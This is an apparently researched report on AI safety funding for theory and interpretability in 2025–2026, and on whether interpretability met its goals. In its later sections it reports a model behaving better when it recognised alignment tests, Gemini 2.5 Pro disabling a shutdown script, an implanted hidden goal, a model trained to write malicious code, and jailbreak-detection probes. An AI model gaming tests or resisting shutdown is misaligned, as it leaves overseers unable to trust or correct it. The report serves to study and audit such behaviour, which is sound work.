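Several people inside and outside MIRI had told Demski to continue with roughly the same research. His main project is a version of Vingean reflection, the old problem of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. He did plan to change how he worked, because MIRI's secrecy had left him somewhat burned out. Unlike some people at MIRI, he also thought secrecy slowed research considerably, since secret work gets so little feedback. If he was right, MIRI's leaders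 had themselves caused some of the slowness that discouraged them.

By January 2026 his position was much better. Grants and donations had covered his research for 2025 and 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), and he was raising money for 2027. In spring 2025 he had worked with four mentees, two of whom co-authored his paper on trust between agents. The original paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known and certain effects. In a second paper, he allowed any action to carry some risk of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which is closer to the situation of a real machine that could, for example, accidentally damage its own hardware.

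Most of Demski's hope for the next stage came from a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, another theorist with ties to MIRI. Eisenstat's research programme received one of the larger theory grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give it $593,000. MIRI was the receiving charity for half of the money, although a year earlier it had decided against handling funds for the whole team.

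A new group, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), also applied to the fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The fund recommended two grants to it totaling $244,000. With Eisenstat's grant, that comes to $837,000, about 2.4% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in the round. Someone involved with AFFINE called its share relatively small and expected the researchers to keep applying for money separately.

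Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both evaluators in that round, on a panel of six that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's money and $43,000 of AFFINE's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published figures only for each panel, so the figures don't show whether Soares argued for or against the theorists.

Garrabrant is harder to trace. He does not appear by name among the fund's 2025 recipients, though he could have received money through a group such as AFFINE.

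AFFINE has since put much of its effort into finding new theorists. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar for thirty people, with Demski, Kosoy and Richard Ngo among the mentors. The organizers told participants not to do empirical work, or anything they could make significant progress on in a month. The organizers believed that funding and status go to research that outsiders can easily assess, so newcomers who might do foundational work instead choose easier and less important problems. They found this habit hard to break, because participants kept trying to guess what results the organizers secretly wanted.

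Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. They enjoyed it and thought it useful, but it will take years to find out whether it produced good theorists. MATS, a programme that matches new safety researchers with mentors, now lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027, according to *AFFINE event prep*, a fundraising page on Manifund, and eventually hopes to build a hub that can support several research organizations.

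## What funders paid for in 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025, while Demski and other theorists who had left MIRI were still looking for money, Open Philanthropy again invited proposals for technical safety research. Agent foundations, which didn't fit any of the four directions in the 2021 call, fell under one of the 21 research areas in the new one, although Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone with another idea to propose that instead.

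### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy put a star on its favourite areas and a dagger on those where it would set a high bar.

| Group of research areas | Starred | Unmarked | Dagger |
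|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, testing and preventing misbehaviour in language models (two groups) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Model transparency, which includes interpretability | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| "Trust from first principles", which includes most of the theory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conceptual work and entirely new approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy wrote that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and that its priorities would probably change. It did not claim that the list ranked areas by importance.

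Open Philanthropy also gave a reason to want theory. Many current safety techniques work only while an AI system can't outsmart the people supervising it. Open Philanthropy expected these techniques to fail for systems far more capable than people, and thought that replacing them would take "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar argument in 2014, but Open Philanthropy wanted a theory of the systems that companies were training, as its detailed guide to the 21 areas shows.

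### Interpretability in the call

Interpretability was a single direction in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, but by 2025 it made up most of a group of seven research areas. The only starred area in the group was applying white-box techniques, which use a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Applicants could propose, for example, to steer a model's behaviour or to find inputs that make it misbehave. Open Philanthropy explained that real-world applications had so far been limited, and that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability beat methods that ignore a model's internals.

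The more basic research areas had no star in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide for applicants. One was the search for better ways to find features. The most popular tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Open Philanthropy called sparse autoencoders a significant breakthrough but listed several faults, such as errors that did not seem to be going away. It preferred proposals that differed substantially from existing methods over small improvements on a standard score.

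Another unmarked area was the study of toy models, small networks that researchers can hope to understand completely. An applicant could, for instance, try to find out how small networks compute the beliefs a perfect Bayesian reasoner would hold after seeing a sequence of symbols. Earlier work had shown only that the networks can represent those beliefs. Explaining a toy model was a smaller goal than fully explaining a modern network, as Olah had wanted to do. Even among toy models, Open Philanthropy preferred those with some connection to large language models.

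Open Philanthropy put a dagger next to designing new language models that are easier to understand. It wrote that the topic had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that Open Philanthropy might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones. It gave almost the same warning, word for word, about research on the nature of agency. Its doubts about tractability therefore applied to some work on neural networks too.

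### Theory in the call

Open Philanthropy described one starred area, the white-box estimation of rare misbehaviour, as a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. Researchers in this area aim to estimate the probability of misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, without first seeing an example. If a model does something terrible once in a billion conversations, developers who test it a million times will almost certainly miss it, but it could still happen often once huge numbers of people use the model.

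In a simplified example, a model misbehaves whenever some internal score goes above 6. Over a million ordinary inputs, the score seems to follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Probably none of those inputs scores above 6, but the formula for the curve gives an input about a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. That estimate could be far too low if very high scores are more common than the formula predicts. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred projects that also tested their methods on events common enough to count. In this example, about 32 inputs in a million should score above 4, and a researcher can check that prediction against the actual number.

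The problem of low-probability estimation comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. The centre's larger project is to develop "heuristic arguments", which would explain a network's behaviour in a mathematically precise way without proving every step. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $1.25 million over two years for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. The larger theory may take a long time, but low-probability estimation gives the centre an intermediate result that an outsider can check by counting.

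The other theoretical area in the group, inductive biases, had neither a star nor a dagger. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several fit the data equally well. A good theory of them might predict whether training is more likely to produce an honest network or one that gives the same answers in training but is only pretending to be honest until it has more freedom.

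Open Philanthropy thought it made more sense to study today's language models by experiment wherever possible, except on questions that experiments cannot settle, such as whether any of an astronomical number of inputs would trigger a dangerous answer. Proposals could not rely heavily on unrealistic assumptions. Researchers had to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims, and the work had to be capable of applying to systems like language models. Ideally, they would test the theory as early as possible, first in toy models and then in real language models. Logical induction would have had little chance of meeting these criteria because its algorithm is impractical.

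Agent foundations came under "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", which was marked with a dagger. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider research on how to identify agents, how an AI might represent goals separately from beliefs, and which superintelligent minds would be reflectively stable. The last topic is close to Demski's work on self-modifying agents. Applicants needed a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult questions. Open Philanthropy preferred that they connect their work to experiments where possible, but did not require it.

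This condition is looser than the one for inductive biases. Open Philanthropy accepted that work on agency had become detached from real AI partly because the systems it concerned did not exist yet. But applicants still had to convince evaluators who doubted they could recognize a good proposal. The shortage of judges that had hampered the 2016 review now put a whole category of applicants at a disadvantage before they had written a proposal.

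The remaining area with a dagger was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Applicants had to argue that the central problems were tractable and that they could get some feedback from the real world. Open Philanthropy had reservations because it thought earlier attempts had failed to make clear progress, especially in finding methods cheap enough to compete with ordinary language models. The summary that Open Philanthropy (2025) posted on the Alignment Forum leaves out this dagger, so it seems to have been less sure about this one than the others.

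### How much money there was

The $40 million was a small part of a fast-growing budget. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August of that year, about as much as in all of 2025. An outside estimate of the 2025 total, based on a somewhat different set of the organization's published grants, is about $400 million.

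These totals cover much more than interpretability research. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. None of the figures separates interpretability from theory, so nobody can calculate either one's share from them. They also include commitments, some of which depend on what the grantee does later.

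The growth makes it easier for a minor topic to receive a large sum, since one percent of the 2024 total is $1.7 million and one percent of $1 billion is $10 million. Coefficient Giving wrote that it still expected to turn down many proposals, including good ones, and that its main constraint was staff time. Limited staff time probably hurts unfamiliar theory more than other work, because grantmakers take longer to understand it.

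### The remark about the funding bar

Benjamin Todd, not Open Philanthropy, claimed that most agent foundations work fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar, the expected value per dollar that a grant has to reach. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was writing in a personal capacity. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024), he listed gaps that other donors might fill and gave agent foundations as an example of work that Open Philanthropy had decided was below its bar "for whatever reason". He added that Open Philanthropy was not infallible and that some of this work might still deserve money.

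Todd was well informed, but he cited no document and did not say how many theorists had applied. The dagger that appeared a few months later fits his description and is better evidence, because Open Philanthropy gave its own reasons for it.

Todd put MIRI in a different category, with organizations from the rationality community, a network of people interested in improving human reasoning that had provided much of MIRI's support. He wrote that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding that whole category. Open Philanthropy had announced that Good Ventures was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It also said it would set a higher bar for grants that might use up the foundation's limited time and attention. A theorist at MIRI could therefore lose access to this money for reasons unrelated to the theory.

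Todd guessed that organizations in the categories he listed had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, organizations that Good Ventures wouldn't support had to produce 1.5 to 3 times as much benefit per dollar as those it would support. The fund gave out over $19 million in that round, more than its target of $5–15 million, and still left funding gaps.

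### Theory that academics can judge

Other funders were spending much more on mathematics by then. In *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners introduced a fund of over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, for an average of £450,000 each. The government planned a second round for that summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

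Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's research priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Information theory and cryptography come first, followed by computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. Interpretability is eighth. The order shows that the institute wanted proposals from people who had never worked on neural networks, though it does not reflect how much money each area receives.

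Debate, a method for supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor, shows what complexity theorists could contribute. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge with limited time picks a winner. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with a thousand steps, and the judge can check only one step. If one system defends a wrong result, its calculation must contain a mistake, which the other system can point out. Theorists can try to prove exactly which questions a judge could settle this way if both systems argued as well as possible. The resulting theorems describe an idealized game, much as MIRI's described an idealized reasoner, but complexity theory has thousands of researchers trained to review such proofs.

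Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner known for her work in cryptography and complexity theory, on the fund's advisory board alongside the machine learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101, judging them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the abilities of the team. Even an elegant theorem would have done badly on at least two of these criteria if it had no plausible use.

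Dewey argued in 2017 that theory was less likely to help if advanced AI resembled existing machine learning. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explained its contribution by stressing the opposite possibility, that today's dominant methods might not scale as expected. In that case, it would be important to have outsiders doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". This is a good argument for funding some agent foundations as insurance. But OpenAI had no say in which projects received its money, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, so its contribution doesn't show that it wanted any particular theory.

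Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, backed the Alignment Project too. It made roughly $10 million in AI safety grants of its own in 2025, mostly for academic research. In its guide, Open Philanthropy had also directed applicants interested in estimating rare misbehaviour to a Schmidt Sciences funding call.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for theory that is even further from ordinary machine learning. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, and formal verification, which is proving that a system meets a precise specification. Its Safeguarded AI programme studies whether such proofs could let people trust the work of an AI they don't understand. A computer can check each step of a proof, but it is harder to check whether the specification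 includes everything people care about.

Coefficient Giving has also made grants of this kind. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists an award for AI safety and complexity theory at the University of Texas at Austin, where Aaronson works. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation, so the decision must have depended much more on Tsimerman's standing than on an assessment of any theorem.

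### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, an organization that wants to make theory central to alignment. Resolution, originally called Sequent, grew out of the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies mathematics to neural network training. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads it. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million was granted outright and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

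The sum is about 11 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in all its general grants from 2016 to 2020. Only part of it will fund theory, because it will also pay for experiments and computing. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for experiments on language models.

One of Resolution's aims is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a way of training AI leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if the training time, the amount of data or some other quantity is large enough. If, for example, the chance of unsafe behaviour were 1/√*n* after *n* training examples, reducing it to 1% would take 10,000 examples, and reducing it to one in a million would take a trillion. A developer cannot work out such numbers from a guarantee that holds for large enough *n* but does not give the rate.

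Logical induction has a similar weakness, but Resolution's guarantees would describe a training method that a company might use. Resolution does not expect to prove these guarantees for neural networks, though. It plans to prove what follows from assumptions about training, then use experiments to try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

Timaeus works on that gap from the other side. It uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, to study why training settles on one solution and not another. In simplified form, an idealized learner assigns each kind of solution a cost of

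*n* × *L* + *λ* × ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error, and *λ* is higher if the network's weights have to be set more precisely. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest cost.

Suppose a crude rule has an average error 0.01 higher than an exact rule, but its *λ* is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the extra error counts 10 against the crude rule and the lower *λ* counts about 69 for it, so the learner favors the crude rule. With 100,000 examples, those figures are 1,000 and about 115, so the learner favors the exact rule. A theory like this might predict when a network will change how it solves a problem, and researchers can look for such changes in real networks. Real training doesn't exactly follow the idealized theory, though, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide suggested research on the difference.

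Resolution also argues that theory has become easier to fund because AI systems can now do some of it. These systems can produce large quantities of experiments and mathematics, but people need ways to reject the bad results. An experiment can rule out a mistaken theory, and a failed proof can expose a mistaken idea before anyone spends money testing it. Resolution claims that theory now offers more ways to detect false progress than experiments that only try to improve a score.

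This is true of checking whether a proof is correct, but the 2016 reviewers mostly worried about whether MIRI's theorems mattered, which an automated proof-checker does not assess. Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that AI systems do not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers, and that all its lines of research could fail.

Resolution lists agent foundations as a promising area, under game theory. It hopes some of the deeper ideas in such long-term agendas could improve existing methods for language models much sooner. But it planned to begin with only some of the listed areas, and said the final selection would depend on which research directors joined. So the grant is not yet evidence that Coefficient Giving has paid for agent foundations.

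By August 2026 Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That month Irving debated Yudkowsky at the third conference of Iliad, a series of meetings for alignment theorists. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky says that current human institutions probably cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signals strong disagreement. Both had spent years on theory. Irving was hiring for a theory team several times larger than Yudkowsky's own, which Yudkowsky had helped to close.

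### Which theory gets funded

These grants suggest the hypothesis that funders pay for theory if it makes claims about trained networks or if researchers in an established academic field can judge it.

| Research | Known funding | Claims about trained networks | Established field to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic arguments and rare misbehaviour | $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center in 2022; starred in the 2025 call | Yes | Partly, statistics |
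| Singular learning theory | Part of Resolution's $160 million | Yes | Statistics and geometry |
| Complexity theory, game theory and learning theory | Part of the Alignment Project's £27 million | Sometimes | Yes |
| Category theory and formal verification | ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts and AFFINE's researchers | $837,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round | Not directly | No |

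The hypothesis fits the larger sums well. The clearest exception is the money for Eisenstat and the former MIRI researchers at AFFINE, who met neither condition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has less need for outside referees because its panels include people who already know this work, such as Soares. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI up to 2020 are a weaker exception, since it gave them mainly out of confidence in the organization.

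Some research belonged to a respected academic field and still struggled to get funding. Decision theory is an old subject in philosophy and economics, and a few philosophers thought highly of MIRI's contribution, but it did not attract large AI safety funders. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper won praise from its specialist reviewer in 2016 but did not get a high rating as safety research. Specialists can confirm that a result is new and correct, but a safety funder also needs a reason to think it will be useful.

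A connection to neural networks isn't always enough, either. Open Philanthropy marked research on more transparent architectures with a dagger, even though those architectures would have been language models. The dagger meant that it had seen little progress for the effort and doubted its own ability to pick good proposals. This suggests instead that theory gets money when the funder has somebody it trusts to judge the work. A machine learning researcher's praise for logical induction served this purpose in MIRI's 2017 grant. Irving's and Tsimerman's reputations may have done the same in 2026, when both grants went through within weeks.

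That explanation covers more cases but is harder to test, because almost any funded project has impressed somebody the funder trusts, and funders rarely publish the proposals they reject. A better test would be whether a funder that doesn't already know the field supports a theorist with strong credentials and a programme unrelated to trained networks. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, may come close to providing that test. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded it to find precise definitions of safety and designs that provably meet them, including for systems that don't exist yet. They have better academic credentials than MIRI had in 2014 and are proposing much of what it proposed then.

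Coefficient Giving's newest initiative, Project Tailwind, gives theorists another way to seek support. Launched in 2026, it looks for people who want to start ambitious AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving especially hoped to attract staff from the leading AI companies. According to Resolution, most safety research at those companies has narrowed to a few mainly experimental approaches. Theorists who apply will have to compete with founders whose previous work is much easier for a grantmaker to assess.

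## Whether interpretability met the goals it was funded for

Funders liked interpretability partly because outsiders could check its progress, and by 2025 they had a lot of work to check. In the 2021 call for proposals, Chris Olah hoped that researchers would separate the several meanings a neuron can have, apply their methods to much larger models, eventually understand a whole network, and catch safety problems that nobody had thought to test for. If interpretability was as tractable as its funders believed, money and effort should have brought those goals closer.

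### Separating the meanings of neurons

In Bergal and Beckstead's call, Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a version whose neurons each had one meaning. The main attempt has been the sparse autoencoder. Its input is the list of numbers that makes up one layer's activity while the model processes a word. It turns these into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few entries that aren't. In a typical version, training minimizes

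reconstruction error + *λ* × (number of non-zero entries),

where *λ* is the price of using one more entry. The result is a dictionary of candidate features, called latents. Google DeepMind trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. To find out what a latent represents, researchers look at the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

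Training has to trade accuracy against simplicity. Suppose the penalty *λ* is 0.1 per latent, and the autoencoder can describe some activity with 20 latents and an error of 0.5, for a total loss of 2.5. Using three more latents would reduce the error to 0.3 but raise the total loss to 2.6, so training favours the shorter, less accurate description.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with those a sparse autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

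In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of autoencoders on a real model. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user has added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity with weights fitted to labelled examples.

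The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless requests that had not appeared in training. They expected a detector built from a few latents to do better on these unfamiliar prompts because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

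Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder latents. The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so it would misorder roughly one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

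The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used their latents to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and had then corrected the data. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned to classify prompts with question marks as harmless. But the team thought it could plausibly have found the flaw with simpler methods.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched autoencoders at detecting concepts and finding flaws in datasets. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to win, but each promising result disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. This confirmation is not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. Researchers at Anthropic,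 however, found autoencoders slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology.

A linear probe also needs labelled examples, so it can detect only problems that somebody has already thought of. Olah mainly hoped to find problems that nobody had anticipated. The DeepMind test is therefore good evidence that autoencoders are a poor way to look for a known concept, but weaker evidence about their value for discovering unknown ones. The team still considered autoencoders useful for exploration, but it stopped prioritising work to improve them and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

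### Larger models and whole networks

Since the 50,000-parameter curve circuit of 2021, researchers have extended interpretability tools to the most capable language models, but detailed explanations have not scaled as far. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that carried out one narrow task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance. Anthropic's later method, circuit tracing, gives up some rigor in its explanations to work on much larger models.

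Researchers are still far from completely explaining how neural networks work. In December 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. One obstacle was the persistent reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. Another was self-repair, in which later components may compensate when researchers switch one off, making it look less important than it is. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so explaining how a model produces one word leaves out much of what matters about its behavior.

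The clearest progress towards full understanding has come from small models designed to be easy to understand. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares a circuit found by Gao's team at OpenAI with one from 2022. The older circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team explained a behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

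The team did this by training new models with sparse internal connections. In 2021 Olah would count a specially designed model as a success only if it performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train. Gao concedes that his method cannot itself scale to the most capable models. He next aims to produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

### Catching problems that nobody tested for

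Understanding models was always meant to make them safer, and interpretability has had better results on that goal. In one Anthropic experiment in 2025, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it. Nanda's team called the experiment great work and said sparse autoencoders were useful for this kind of search. But it cautioned that the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to implant the goal, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. An auditor looking for a goal that arose by accident might have no such documents to find.

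When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

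This is probably the best example of interpretability improving the audit of a commercial model. The tests had stopped measuring what Anthropic wanted to know, and better test questions might not have helped, because the model could also recognize text written by AI. The 8% is somewhat uncertain because the direction might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so changing it might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour. Nanda's team considered this and thought it unlikely.

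The method was much simpler than sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular tool. Researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts like awareness of being tested, but they did no better at removing that awareness from the model. People had also worried for years that models might behave differently under test. The researchers had repaired a test for a known danger, which is valuable, but Olah had hoped interpretability would uncover unknown ones.

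A method from July 2026 comes closer to that. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. At each layer, a language model keeps a vector *h* for every word or part of a word in the text. The final layer converts its vector into a score for each item in the model's vocabulary. To interpret a vector from an earlier layer, the researchers estimate how small changes in it would affect the final vectors at that point in the text and afterwards. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*, and then calculate

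scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)),

where "norm" rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to score its vocabulary, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging matters because a piece of activity may lead to a word in one prompt by accident. If it makes the word more likely across many prompts, it probably represents something the model could put into words. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that a few of these word directions can describe.

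In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7. In another, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The model therefore uses the J-space in some kinds of reasoning, and not only to reflect the answer it is about to give, while much routine processing happens elsewhere.

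During alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model had not written. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions, they sometimes uncovered harmful tendencies that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens works without labelled examples of deception, so an auditor might notice a problem without having predicted it.

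The J-space has some of the appeal of the small social-reasoning region that Olah imagined in 2021. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activity, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic invited that commentary. It also includes a contribution from Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

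But the lens is not yet a reliable lie detector. It shows only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. Anthropic also points out that most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and simple factual recall, does not involve the J-space. If complicated deception depends on the kind of reasoning that uses the J-space, an auditor may find signs of it there, but the lens could fail to show a harmful habit that the model carries out automatically.

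Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to change a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became more common in its J-space. This is promising, but it raises a version of Christiano's 2021 worry that training a model to look harmless internally could merely hide the problem. The researchers trained on what the model said, not directly on what the lens showed, which may reduce that risk without removing it.

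### The reassessments of 2025

Nanda was once optimistic about interpretability, but he had become doubtful well before his team announced its change of direction. In September 2025, Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision of the field Nanda once dreamed of was "probably dead".

Earlier that year, Nanda had published his main argument against the common view that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect a deceptive AI. People held that view because an AI can easily fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its internal activity. Nanda replied that interpretability also has serious weaknesses. Its tools miss things, and without a list of true features, researchers can't easily tell how much they have missed. Networks also seem to contain many messy rules for special cases alongside their cleaner structure.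 The most serious weakness is that finding no sign of deception doesn't show that there is none. A capable AI might learn to organize its activity in ways that an auditor's tools can't read.

He still thought developers should combine interpretability with other methods, and that it could more easily show that a model was misaligned than that it was safe. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a probe catches 80% of dangerous actions and a second system that reads the model's written reasoning catches 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 20% of 10%, or 2%, of dangerous actions will escape both. If the same actions fool both systems, up to 10% will escape. A fairly weak interpretability tool is therefore worth having if it fails on different cases from the other methods.

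His team's new approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability, was to choose a task connected to safety, such as extracting a hidden goal, and try the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, the team started by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether an instruction to finish some maths problems took priority over an instruction to allow the shutdown. Once the team clarified which took priority, Gemini always complied, so the team did not need to examine its internal activity. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for simple methods and measurable tasks.

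*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, May 2025) went further and argued that the whole approach was mistaken. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott saw no reason to expect that researchers could understand an AI from its smallest parts. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte long, about a billion times smaller. An explanation that short leaves out many details, including the unusual cases where safety problems often occur.

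Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and listed methods that had disappointed people. In a 2020 test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, the maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, other researchers found what looked like a clear role for a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted the field's funding and attention to follow this record rather than the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers".

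The compression argument weakens the hope of a short explanation of an entire model, but an auditor usually has a narrower question. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with being tested without understanding all of Sonnet 4.5. Hendrycks and Hiscott's judgment about interpretability's returns was harsh even in May 2025, and the audit and the Jacobian lens have since made it harder to defend. Still, the audit partly supports their alternative, representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns across many neurons without explaining each circuit. Hendrycks has helped develop that method, so he has a professional interest in it, much as Olah had in circuits.

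### The case for continuing

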